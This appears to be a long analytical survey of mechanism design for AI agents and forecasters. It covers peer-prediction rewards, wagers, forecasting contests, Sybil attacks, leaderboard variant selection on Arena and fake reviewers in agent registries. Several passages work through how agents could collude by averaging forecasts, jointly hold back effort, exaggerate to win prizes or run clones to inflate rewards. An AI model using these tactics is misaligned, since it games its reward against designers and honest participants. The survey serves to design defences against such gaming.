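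A designer could avoid peers by running one model repeatedly. Robertson (2026), in *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, rewards a model for giving consistent answers to the same question and different answers to different questions. This measures how much an answer reveals about the question, which peer agreement understates. If good and bad answers are equally common and each agent is right 80% of the time, a report carries 0.19 nats of information about the truth but only 0.07 about a peer's report. However, a model that answered each question with a hash of it would earn the maximum reward without colluding with another agent. The proof excludes this by assuming that a model can distort its answer only in ways that don't depend on the question.

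### Peer Elicitation Games

In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), one 7B model answers questions, and three others, the discriminators, report yes or no on whether each answer is correct. Kong's determinant payment scores each discriminator against its peers, and the answering model earns a reward for matching the discriminators' majority verdict. The method adjusts the models' output probabilities without changing their weights. In the experiments, it did so ten times on batches of eight questions.

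Chen and colleagues prove that each agent's regret, the total reward it misses compared with the best fixed strategy in hindsight, grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds. Quadrupling the number of rounds therefore halves the limit on average regret per round. They also claim that the discriminators' strategies converge to a unique, truthful equilibrium.

These results depend on the agents staying close to honesty. Always saying "correct" is also an equilibrium under determinant payments, so the truthful equilibrium can't be unique among all strategies. The proof of the regret bound also assumes that payments are concave near honesty, meaning that a strategy halfway between two others earns at least their average. Kong's payment violates this assumption. An agent that hides 10% of its "bad" signals earns 81% of the honest payment, so one that hides 5% should earn at least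 90.5%, the average of 81% and 100%, but it earns 90.25%. The payment still rises towards honesty, so the method may work in practice, but the proof doesn't establish the bound.

Compared with the best alternative method, accuracy rose from 78.0% to 87.0% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 88.6% to 91.8% on the easier ARC questions, and from 60.0% to 70.7% on MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, it rose from 18.1% to 22.5%, still below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

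It is less clear that the gains came from honesty. On ARC-Challenge, the discriminators began with accuracies of 57%, 60% and 83%, and all finished between 85% and 86%, as one would expect if the weaker ones had moved towards the others' verdicts. The method adjusts verdicts on individual questions, whereas Kong's guarantee assumes that an agent applies the same strategy to every question. Moving towards peers helps when their combined judgement is good, but it may not correct a mistake they share. In one example, all three discriminators initially accepted a mouse running from a coyote as a learned behaviour, and two still did afterwards. Chen and colleagues did not test discriminators that colluded.

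## Contests and wagers when the outcome becomes known

When the outcome of a question becomes known, a designer can pay each agent separately with a proper scoring rule. Many designers compare agents anyway, either to keep the total cost fixed or to identify the best forecaster. Only some of these comparisons preserve the incentive to report honestly for an agent acting alone, and none of the usual ones stops agents from profiting by colluding.

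### The weighted-score wager

In a wager, each agent submits a probability and a stake, which is the most it can lose. Lambert, Langford and colleagues proposed the standard design in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting* (2008):

profit = own stake × (own score − stake-weighted average score)

The average includes the agent's own score. The score can come from any proper scoring rule with values between 0 and 1. The examples below use 1 − (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose four agents each stake 1.

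| Forecast | Score if event happens | Profit | Score if it doesn't | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.64 | −0.175 | 0.84 | +0.225 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | +0.145 | 0.36 | −0.255 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.065 | 0.75 | +0.135 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | +0.095 | 0.51 | −0.105 |

The profits sum to zero, so the designer pays nothing. An agent that improves its score also raises the average in proportion to its share of the stakes, so each agent here keeps three quarters of any improvement. The rest of its profit depends on the other agents' scores, which it can't influence. It therefore maximises its expected profit by maximising its expected score, which it does by reporting its true belief.

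According to *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (Cummings, Pennock and Wortman Vaughan, 2016), this design is the only kind of wager without randomness that is truthful, sums to zero, treats all agents alike, gives agents no benefit from splitting a stake over several identities, and never lets an agent raise both its own expected profit and another agent's by changing its report.

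But the wager can reward an agent that has no information of its own. Suppose a fifth agent sees the four forecasts, stakes 1 and reports their average, 0.6. It earns 0.02 whether or not the event happens. Chen, Devanur and colleagues pointed out this guaranteed profit in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* (2014). Their alternative compares an agent's score with the score that the other agents' average forecast would get, rather than with the average of their scores. The fifth agent then earns nothing. Keeping forecasts sealed until everyone has submitted would also help, unless the fifth agent could guess the average.

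### Collusion by averaging

Two agents that disagree can secure a profit in much the same way. Suppose the agents that believe 0.4 and 0.8 both report 0.6.

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Joint score if honest | 1.60 | 1.20 |
| Joint score if both report 0.6 | 1.68 | 1.28 |
| Joint profit in the wager if honest | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Joint profit in the wager if both report 0.6 | +0.01 | +0.01 |

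Their joint score rises by 0.08 in either case. The quadratic rule penalises the square of each error, so one large error and one small error lose more points than two medium ones. The gain equals the sum of the squared distances between the agents' beliefs and their average, here 0.2² + 0.2². Agents that disagreed three times as much would therefore gain nine times as much.

If the designer pays each agent's score separately, the designer bears the cost. In the wager, the pair gains 0.04 and the other two agents lose 0.02 each. The pair keeps only half of the 0.08 because it holds half of the stakes, and its higher scores also raise the average it is measured against. The partners can agree that each receives its honest profit plus 0.02, which leaves both better off whatever the outcome.

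*Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (Chun and Shachter, 2011) uses the term "arbitrage" for this kind of guaranteed joint gain. The statistician Simon French had described it in the 1980s for a class of scoring rules that includes the quadratic rule. Chun and Shachter prove that every strictly proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event allows it, although the best common report isn't always the plain average. With a logarithmic score, for example, the agents can all report the geometric mean of their probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities of yes and no sum to 1.

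In a wager, a coalition's gain equals its gain under separate scoring multiplied by the share of the stakes held by agents outside it. A coalition of all the agents therefore gains nothing. If there are many agents with equal stakes and similar levels of disagreement, the most profitable coalition holds half of the stakes.

Small coalitions would be hard to notice, though. Metaculus bases its Peer score on logarithmic scores. If two of its 173 bots estimated an event's probability at 0.4 and 0.8 but both reported 0.62, their joint score on that question would rise by about 0.18, while each other bot would lose only about 0.001.

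Agents may also take part in collusion without knowing it. Chun and Shachter describe a web portal that collects forecasts and pays each forecaster what its own forecast would have earned, but submits a common forecast for all of them. The portal keeps the difference and needs no knowledge of the subject. A service that sits between many AI agents and a forecasting contest could do the same.

Averaging doesn't necessarily make the combined forecast worse. A designer who uses only the stake-weighted average and the quadratic rule gets 0.6 whether or not the agents average their forecasts. But if they do, the designer can't see that the two agents disagreed or learn which of them was more accurate. The lost disagreement could matter more than the money, since a designer who sees four similar forecasts may trust them too much.

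### The search for payments that prevent it

Chun and Shachter thought it unlikely that any strictly proper payment rule could prevent arbitrage. *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) presents one that works if every forecast stays at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1. Under this rule, a coalition's total payment depends only on the sum of its forecasts. Raising the sum increases the payment if the event happens and reduces it if it doesn't, so no change to the sum can increase the payment in both cases.

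The payments make the rule impractical. They depend on a large power of the difference between the sum of all forecasts and half the number of agents. With five agents and forecasts between 0.1 and 0.9, that power must exceed 35, and Freeman and colleagues estimate that payments could reach 10¹³. The designer could scale all payments down, but agents whose forecasts average about 0.5 would then earn almost nothing whatever they reported.

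Freeman and colleagues also offer rules with weaker incentives and ordinary payments. One rule pays every agent the score of the median forecast. A coalition can gain only by moving the median, and any move lowers the score under one of the outcomes. Honesty is never worse than lying, and it is strictly better when the agent's own forecast is the median. But good and bad forecasters earn the same, so Freeman and colleagues combine a small share of the median payment with a payment of $1 for being on the right side of 50%. The combined rule pays an agent that reported 0.9 differently from one that reported 0.1, but an agent that believes the probability is 0.9 loses little, and often nothing, by reporting 0.6.

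Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, removed the restriction on forecasts while keeping honesty strictly best for each agent. With m agents, their rule is:

payment = own score − (m − 1)² × score of the others' average forecast + α × average probability the others gave to the actual outcome

The designer can set α to any negative number or to a sufficiently large positive one. The score is 1 − 2(1 − p)², where p is the probability the agent gave to the actual outcome. Only the agent's own score depends on its report, so honest reporting is still best for an agent acting alone.

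The multiplier (m − 1)² ensures that agents gain nothing by averaging their forecasts. When the agents in the example move from 0.4 and 0.8 to 0.6, their own scores rise by 0.16 in total (twice the earlier figure because of the 2 in the formula). But each agent is also one of the "others" in its partner's payment. The scores of the others' average forecasts rise by 0.0178 in total, and multiplying this by 9 gives 0.16, which exactly offsets the gain. In general, a coalition's total payment depends only on its average forecast, and the α term ensures that changing this average lowers the total under at least one outcome.

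This answers Chun and Shachter's question but doesn't solve the practical problem. With 100 agents the multiplier is 9,801, so an agent's payment depends far more on other agents' accuracy than on its own. Agents also earn more when the others are wrong, which gives the members of a coalition a reason to all be wrong.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives an example in which four agents are all certain that an event will happen, and α is just below zero. If they all report that it certainly won't, each expects about 16 points more than it would get for honesty, under a rule whose basic score runs only from −1 to 1. Neyman calls this an expected arbitrage, as distinct from an arbitrage, because the agents would lose if the event didn't happen. He proves that whenever an expected arbitrage exists, the members can share the proceeds so that none expects to lose and at least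 one expects to gain. He leaves open whether any strictly proper rule can prevent it.

Later in 2024, Edwards's *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* proposed pairing agents at random after they report and paying each its own score minus its partner's. Edwards withdrew the paper that November. The proposal doesn't prevent even ordinary arbitrage. If the agents that believe 0.4 and 0.8 are paired with each other, their joint payment is zero whatever they report. If they are paired with the other two agents, which happens two thirds of the time, they still earn an extra 0.08 between them by both reporting the average of their beliefs. Averaging therefore never reduces their joint payment, and its expected gain is 0.053.

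### Why a single prize rewards exaggeration

The wager pays in proportion to the difference in scores, whereas a winner-takes-all contest pays only for finishing first. Rewarding only first place distorts the incentives of even an agent that acts alone.

Suppose three agents forecast the same event, and the best score wins. They believe its probability is 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The highest forecast wins if the event happens, and the lowest wins if it doesn't, so the middle agent can't win if all three report what they believe. If it reported 0.71 instead, it would have a 0.6 chance of winning by its own estimate.

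More questions reduce the problem but don't remove it. Suppose a contest has 297 independent questions, as many as Metaculus asked, and 21 agents all believe that each event has a 90% chance. If they all say so, they tie, and each has a 4.8% chance of the prize. An agent that instead says 92% every time has a worse expected score than the others, but it no longer ties with them. It wins outright if at least 271 of the events happen, which has about a 27% chance.

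Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who care about both their own score and beating a rival. They found that such forecasters should typically push their probabilities towards 0 or 1, so well-calibrated forecasters can look overconfident. A designer who knows how strongly they are competing can adjust for this, but one who takes the forecasts at face value will be overconfident too. The same incentive would apply to a forecasting model whose training reward depended on its final rank, as it does for the agents in ArenaRL on other tasks.

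### When reputation rewards herding instead

Agents may also care how capable their record makes them look, because clients or employers choose among them on that basis. Economists have found that this concern can push forecasts towards the consensus.

In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), Scharfstein and Stein studied managers who invest one after another. Skilled managers tend to see the same evidence, while unskilled ones see unrelated noise. Agreement is therefore a sign of skill, and a manager who fails along with others can plausibly blame bad luck. One who fails alone looks incompetent. The later manager may then copy the earlier one despite having contrary evidence. (This differs from an information cascade, in which agents copy because they believe that the others know better.)

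*The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) compares forecasters concerned with their reputation to forecasters in a contest. Suppose a forecaster's clients expect honesty, the usual value of some quantity is 0, and the forecaster's private signal is 4. If the two deserve equal weight, the honest forecast is 2, from which clients would infer a signal of 4. Clients judge ability by how close the signal was to the truth, which the forecaster expects to be about 2. The forecaster therefore wants clients to infer a signal of 2, and so forecasts 1. Once clients anticipate this, they can no longer recover the exact signal, and forecasts become vaguer instead of systematically too close to 0. In a winner-takes-all contest, forecasters put too much weight on their private signals, so their forecasts are too spread out.

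The direction of the distortion depends on what an agent gains by being right alone and what it loses by being wrong alone. If an agent must choose between two answers and everyone else has chosen the other one, it does better to dissent when:

chance of being right × (pay for being right alone − pay for being wrong with the crowd) > chance of being wrong × (pay for being right with the crowd − pay for being wrong alone)

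| Payment | Right alone | Right with crowd | Wrong with crowd | Wrong alone | Dissent pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Prize shared by correct agents, ten in all | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 9% |
| Extra penalty for a lone mistake | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 67% |

A shared prize can help a designer get agents to reveal their private signals. In the running example, an agent paid only for being correct would say "good" even after seeing "bad". If ten agents split a fixed prize among those who are correct, there is an equilibrium in which agents that see "bad" say so about half the time. An agent that says "bad" is less likely to be correct, but if it is, it shares the prize with fewer others. Retiring any agent that makes a mistake its peers avoided would have the opposite effect, and the operator might hear about the bad answers only when most of the agents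 had already noticed them.

### A lottery instead of a ranking

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, keep the single prize but remove the reward for exaggeration. They turn scores into chances of winning, so that a slightly better score gives an agent a slightly better chance. For one question and n agents, the rule is:

chance of winning = 1/n + 1/n × (own score − average score of the others)

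The agents' chances of winning always sum to 1. Because an agent's own score enters with a fixed positive weight, it maximises its chance of winning by maximising its expected score. In the example with beliefs of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the agent with the belief of 0.6 now has a 33.7% chance if it reports 0.6 and a 33.3% chance if it reports 0.71. The agent's attitude to risk doesn't matter, since it either wins the prize or doesn't.

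The lottery keeps agents honest but makes the result depend largely on luck, so on a single question the best forecaster wins only a little more often than the others. With many questions, Witkowski and colleagues hold a separate lottery for each and give the prize to the agent that wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of winning the prize then approaches certainty as the number of questions grows. Honesty remains the best strategy provided that learning about one event doesn't change an agent's beliefs about the others.

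However, the number of questions needed can be very large. If one of two agents scores 0.02 better per question on average, it wins each lottery with probability 0.51 and needs nearly 6,800 questions for a 95% chance of the prize. If both agents could be trusted to report honestly, comparing their total scores might take only a little over 100 questions to give the same chance, for instance when every event has a 70% chance and the weaker agent always says 84%.

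Chen, Liu and Wang (2018), in *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms*, apply the same idea to wagers for a different reason. In the weighted-score wager, agents risk only a small part of their stakes (the largest loss in the four-agent example is 0.255). In the randomized version, each agent gets lottery tickets in proportion to what the ordinary wager would have paid it, and the winner takes all the stakes.

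A lottery does not stop agents from colluding by averaging their reports, because each agent's chance of winning rises in step with its score. If the agents that put the probability at 0.4 and 0.8 entered a four-agent contest under Witkowski and colleagues' rule, and both reported 0.6 instead of their true beliefs, the chance that one of them wins would rise by 1.3 percentage points whatever the outcome.

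### Holding back effort together

Agents paid by comparison with their peers can also collude by doing less work. Profits in the wager sum to zero however good the forecasts are, so the group as a whole earns nothing from research.

Suppose an event is equally likely to happen or not, and an agent can pay 0.05 for research that lets it make a well-calibrated forecast of either 0.8 or 0.2. The research raises its expected score from 0.75 to 0.84. If four agents stake equal amounts, research raises each agent's expected profit by 0.0675 whatever the others do, so each would pay for it. But if all four pay, their profits average zero before costs, and they end up 0.05 worse off than if none had. All four would therefore gain by agreeing to skip the research, though each would be tempted to break the agreement.

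People in a similar position have kept such an understanding going. *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2005) studied 142 workers on a British fruit farm. For the first half of the season, the farm based each worker's pay on how much they picked relative to the average in the field that day. If everyone picked less, the rate per kilogram rose to compensate. The farm then switched to a fixed rate per kilogram, so one worker's effort no longer reduced the others' pay.

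After the farm switched from relative pay to a fixed rate, average productivity rose from about 5 to about 8 kilograms an hour, and the researchers estimated that the change raised productivity by at least 50%. Workers picked less when more of their friends were in the same field, but only under relative pay. Because the farm switched everyone at once, the weather or workers' increasing experience could in principle explain some of the overall rise, but neither would easily explain the pattern with friends.

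The workers held back only where they could see each other. Relative pay did not reduce productivity for one type of fruit, which grew on tall bushes that hid pickers from their neighbours. Bandiera and colleagues therefore rule out pure altruism, since workers who simply cared about each other's earnings would have slowed down behind the bushes as well. Visibility seems to have mattered because workers could notice who was picking too fast and respond.

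The study's subjects were people who had friendships and spent a whole season together, so its numbers don't transfer to software, though the role of observation might. AI agents that share a workspace or a live leaderboard can easily check whether the others are holding back and adjust their own effort in the next round. A designer who rewards agents relative to their peers can make this harder by hiding each agent's work and scores from the others until the contest ends.

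## Multiple identities and cloned entrants

A party that enters a contest under several names has no partners to watch, unlike the fruit pickers, who had to watch each other because any of them could gain by speeding up. An operator that has built one agent can also run a hundred copies under separate names for little more than the computing cost.

### Why fake identities are hard to exclude

The term "Sybil attack" first appeared in John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which credits Brian Zill with suggesting it. The paper considers a network whose members know each other only through messages. To establish that two identities belong to different parties, a member can trust an authority, test the identities itself, or let identities it has already accepted vouch for new ones.

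The only direct test is a task that one party couldn't do alone. For example, a tester could give every identity a different computational puzzle and a time limit. But the task has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so a party with 50 times that participant's resources can pass as 50 identities. The tests must also run at the same time. Otherwise the party can reuse the same computers for each test and create any number of identities.

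Suppose a newcomer needs five existing identities to vouch for it. An attacker that already has five can use them to admit as many more as it likes. Even an attacker with minimal resources can get several identities accepted if honest participants run their tests at different times. With 100 honest participants, it can present a different identity to each group of five and get 20 accepted.

Douceur concludes that, without a central authority, a network can exclude fake identities only if three conditions hold. All participants must have nearly the same resources, all identities must be tested at the same time across the whole network, and the number of participants required to vouch for an identity must exceed the number of dishonest participants. He considers these conditions unrealistic for large networks. The first seems especially unrealistic for AI agents, since a large developer may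 have thousands of times the computing power of a small business that runs one agent.

Some networks implicitly depend on an authority. For example, a system that identifies computers by their internet addresses relies on the organisations that allocate those addresses. Douceur warns that an apparently unrelated change in how they allocate addresses could remove the system's protection against multiple identities.

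### Reputation rules that treat everyone alike

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation rule can make fake identities worthless when a designer can't exclude them. A symmetric rule depends only on the pattern of who has rated or dealt with whom, not on which identity is which.

In a copying attack, the attacker creates a fake counterpart for every other participant in a market and has the fakes rate each other, and the attacker, in exactly the same pattern as the originals. The best-rated agent's counterpart then occupies the same position as the agent itself, so a symmetric rule must give them the same score, and the attacker owns an identity that ties for first place. The only symmetric rules that resist this attack are those that never rank anyone above anyone else.

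Cheng and Friedman also proved that some asymmetric rules are sybilproof, as Prost (2026) notes in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*. An asymmetric rule gives certain identities a special role. It might measure everyone's reputation from one participant's viewpoint, by following links outwards from the identities that participant already trusts. Copying the market then achieves nothing unless one of those links leads into the copy. But two participants may see different scores for the same agent, and a newcomer with no links has no score.

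### When splitting and merging conflict

Rules that discourage an agent from creating extra identities can encourage groups of agents to pose as a single agent. In *Sybil-proof Answer Querying Mechanism* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2020), a requester puts a question to its contacts in a social network, who pass it on to theirs until it reaches someone who knows the answer. The requester then pays each agent on the chain that led to the answer, based on the agent's position and the length of the chain.

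An agent could insert fake identities into the chain to collect several payments, and neighbours on the chain could pose as a single agent. Zhang and colleagues prove that no scheme of this kind can prevent both if it pays everyone on the chain and three or more agents can collude. One version of their own scheme pays as follows:

| Agents on the chain | Payments, from first agent to answerer | Total |
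|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 40, 60 | 100 |
| 3 | 16, 24, 36 | 76 |

A lone agent gets 100. If it splits into two, the total is still 100, and if it splits into three, the total falls to 76, so it never gains by splitting. Two agents that pose as one also gain nothing, but three agents that pose as one raise their total from 76 to 100.

The payment to the middle agent causes the conflict. To discourage every split into two, 100 must be at least 40 + 60, 40 must be at least 16 + 24, and 60 must be at least 24 + 36. Together these conditions count the middle agent's payment of 24 twice, so 100 must be at least 16 + 24 + 24 + 36. To discourage three agents from merging, 100 must be no more than 16 + 24 + 36. Both requirements can hold only if the middle agent gets nothing. A scheme that pays only the first agent and the answerer avoids the conflict, but then the agents in between gain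 nothing from passing the question on.

### What extra identities earn

Suppose 50 identities answer questions like those in the running example, and the designer pairs them at random under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. One party runs ten of them, examines each answer once, and has all ten report what it saw.

Each of these identities has 49 possible partners, nine of which belong to the same party. With an outside partner, it earns the usual 0.065 on average. With one of its own, it always agrees on the shared question and agrees by chance across different questions 61.5% of the time, so it earns 0.385. Its overall average is:

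9/49 × 0.385 + 40/49 × 0.065 = 0.124

The party therefore earns 1.24 for work that would earn a single identity 0.065. Just over half of the 1.24 comes from collecting ten payments for one examination, and the rest comes from the party's identities agreeing with one another.

The party hasn't lied so far, but it now has a reason to. When two of its identities are paired, it earns most if its reports are evenly divided between "good" and "bad", because chance matches are then rarest. With ten identities, it does best by reporting about a fifth of its "good" signals as "bad", choosing the same signals for every identity. This raises the average payment to 0.131. A party with five or fewer of the 50 identities would still do best by being honest.

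Cloning can also raise an agent's total reward when events settle every question. Suppose each entrant's reward is its own score minus the average of the others' scores, as in Metaculus's Peer score. An agent that scores one point more than each of its four rivals earns 1. If it enters four identical copies, each copy competes against the three other copies and the four rivals, whose average is 3/7 of a point above the rivals' score. Each copy therefore earns 4/7, and the four together earn 16/7, or about 2.3.

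| Identical copies | Each copy earns | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 2.29 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 3.08 |

The agent's gain comes out of its rivals' scores. With many copies, its total score approaches 4, the sum of its one-point leads over each rival. A below-average agent would multiply its losses in the same way, so only good forecasters have a reason to clone themselves.

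Witkowski and colleagues' lottery also gives weak forecasters a reason to enter under several identities, because every entrant starts with an equal chance of the prize. An agent that is exactly as good as its four rivals has a 20% chance of winning with one identity and a 50% chance with four. If its score is 0.1 worse than theirs on average, using four identities still raises its chance from 18% to 47%.

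The stake-weighted wager avoids this problem. In their work on randomised wagers, Chen and colleagues call a wager sybilproof if an agent can't raise its expected profit by dividing its stake among several identities that all make the same forecast. In the earlier four-agent example, the agent that forecast 0.8 made a profit of 0.145 when the event happened. If it divides its stake equally among four identities, each makes about 0.036 and the total is unchanged, because the stake-weighted average score stays the same. The agent could earn more by entering extra identities with new money, but one identity with the same total stake would earn just as much.

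Agents with the same forecast gain nothing by merging their stakes either, so the conflict in Zhang and colleagues' chains doesn't arise here. Agents with different beliefs can still profit by averaging their forecasts, as described in the previous section.

### Entering many variants on a leaderboard

Leaderboards give developers another reason to enter several versions of an agent, because they can publicise the best result and ignore the rest. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by public vote. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one. The site estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses, adjusting for the strength of its opponents.

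*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined records of about two million of these comparisons. It found that Meta tested 27 private variants in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. Developers could see the private results and choose which version to release. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

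Every measured score includes some luck. A developer that tests several variants of a model and publishes the highest score tends to pick a lucky one, so the published score is too high on average even if the variants are identical. Singh and colleagues tested this by secretly submitting the same model twice. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with margins of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

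The first difference is well within ordinary noise, as the platform pointed out. But a developer can exploit that noise by choosing the best of many results. If the margins are 95% intervals, the best of ten identical copies would score about 17 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 22 points too high.

Singh and colleagues report larger gains from their own simulation, but they do so inconsistently, giving about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers arbitrarily chose the spread of scores that determined the result. The company estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The gap between this estimate and the figures above comes largely from how many votes each variant receives, since more votes mean less noise.

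LMArena also argues that any substantial gain must come from finding a better model, which a good benchmark should help developers do. This is a fair point about variants that really differ, but a developer that tests more variants may still rank above a rival whose models are better on average but who submitted only one. The developer also learns more about what the site's visitors ask. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

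They recommended publishing every private result and limiting each developer to perhaps three variants at a time. LMArena replied that any developer could already test as many variants as capacity allowed. Arena's policy as of April, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still permits multiple private variants, but labels a tested model's score "preliminary" until enough people have voted after its release. New votes dilute the effect of luck in the earlier ones, but a score that used only votes cast after release would remove this bias immediately.

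Developers can gain from clones even if every result is public. Suppose ten developers have equally good models, so each has a 10% chance of first place. If one enters ten identical copies, it has ten of the 19 entries and a 53% chance. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proves more generally that, under the current ranking method, a developer with a competitive model gains by submitting another copy if there are enough models and enough votes per pair. The paper compares this method with You-Rank-We-Rank, in which developers also rank their own models. A developer that has to commit to an order in advance would find it harder to profit from whichever copy turns out to be lucky.

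### Giving similar entries less weight

A designer can also leave clones in the pool and make similar entries share their influence. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) applies this to learning from people's preferences between answers. Each answer's weight is the fraction of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other answer in the data.

Suppose answers lie on a scale from 0 to 1, and the data contain one at 0.2 and one at 0.8. Points below 0.5 are closer to the first answer and points above 0.5 are closer to the second, so each answer gets a weight of 0.5. Then somebody adds a near copy of the second answer at 0.82.

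| Answer | Equal weights | Clone-robust weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 0.82 (the near copy) | 0.33 | 0.19 |

With equal weights, the upper answer and its copy would together have two thirds of the influence, but with clone-robust weights they share the half that the original had alone. The paper proves that a preference model fitted with these weights changes little when someone adds near copies.

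*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) treats the problem more generally, so the items might also be data points or benchmark tasks. It requires that weights don't depend on the items' labels, that they change smoothly as items move, and that clones share weight.

These methods need a measure of similarity, which an attacker can try to fool. Rewording a copy might make it different enough from the original to get full weight. The weights can also penalise honest agreement. If ten agents independently see that an answer is bad and say so, a designer who measures similarity only by their reports would treat them as clones and discard most of the evidence. The designer therefore needs some other sign of common origin, such as shared code, funding or ownership.

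### Fake reviewers in agent registries

ERC-8004, launched in January 2026, is a protocol that lets AI agents register an identity on a blockchain and collect public reviews, so that strangers can decide whether to deal with them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and review on three blockchains up to 13 May. By then the registries held more than 173,000 agents and 155,000 reviews.

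The protocol's one rule against self-promotion is that an agent's registered owner or operator can't review it. An owner can get around this by sending a little money to a new wallet and writing the review from there. Xiong and colleagues therefore looked for reviewers whose wallets got their first funds from the same source, either directly or through a chain of other wallets.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
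|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviews from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no reviews once those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

A common source of funds does not prove common control, because customers of the same exchange, or users of a platform that pays their set-up costs, might also share one. The behaviour of the largest groups is stronger evidence. Their members went through long lists of agents and gave the same scores with the same labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

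Among agents that also had other reviews, the flagged reviews raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues didn't establish whether anyone lost money as a result.

The scores would be easy to manipulate in any case. At least 98.7% of reviews on each chain came with no evidence that the reviewer had ever paid or used the agent. One more perfect rating would lift the median agent's score above 90 out of 100. On Base, that rating costs about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent had received about 70 cents in payments, or 259 times as much. The protocol also accepts almost any number as a rating and averages the ratings, so a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce the most-reviewed agent's score from 99.9 to zero, even though it had 1,552 reviews.

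The number of registered agents is a poor guide to the number of working ones. Only 3% to 15% of agents on each chain had both a valid registration file and a declared service. It is also hard to tell from wallets how many parties are involved. The top 1% of wallets own 58.5% of agents on Ethereum, but some of those wallets belong to platforms that register identities for others, and one party may hold many small wallets. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues, 2025) shows that hidden splitting can even make ownership look less equal. If two parties hold 10 units each and one splits its 10 into 9 and 1, standard measures of inequality rise.

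Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is a more direct comparison. The security company Wiz reported in February 2026 that Moltbook's database listed about 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents per owner. Owners may have legitimate reasons to run many agents, but a vote among those agents would be weak evidence of how many independent parties agreed.

### Ratings based on payments

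A rating system can make fake identities expensive by counting only money that has reached honest businesses. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) propose such a system for agents that buy services from each other online. They work at Circle, which issues the digital dollar used in most of these payments.

Anduin calculates a separate rating for each buyer, so it is asymmetric in Cheng and Friedman's sense. It starts with the providers the buyer already pays, finds their other customers, and then identifies the new providers those customers pay. A new provider's rating is higher when more money connects it to the buyer through these payments.

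An attacker can create thousands of fake customers and have them pay its own fake provider, since it gets that money back. But to connect those customers to the buyer, it must also pay providers that the buyer uses, and it can't recover those payments. Ramji and colleagues prove that the fake provider's rating can't exceed the total the attacker has paid to the buyer's providers. An attacker that pays them $2 gets a rating of at most 2, whether it uses one identity or a thousand. The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the buyer's existing providers.

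The test compared three versions with a standard recommendation method that counts how many of a provider's customers have a provider in common with the buyer. It used 90 days of real payments and 813 buyers who went on to try a new provider.

| | Anduin, best version | Counting shared customers |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's actual next provider ranked first | 22.8% | 23.2% |
| Cost of ranking first for all 813 buyers | $8,259 | $358 |
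| Cost of reaching the top 25 for all of them | $554 | $50 |
| Cost of ranking first for the largest buyer | $291 | $1.86 |

Anduin was thus about 23 times as expensive to manipulate and predicted buyers' choices about equally well. Whether that is enough to deter an attacker depends on what the attacker could gain. The 813 buyers had spent $41,331 in total, so $8,259 is a serious obstacle. But the largest buyer had spent $12,612, and $291 is only 2.3% of that. The true cost may be lower, because the attacker receives real services for its payments and might be able to use or resell them.

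The system can't help a buyer that has never paid anyone, and it can't rate a provider until at least one connected customer has used it. It also measures popularity more than quality, since a payment doesn't show that the customer was satisfied. An attacker could provide honest service until it has a good rating and then start to cheat.

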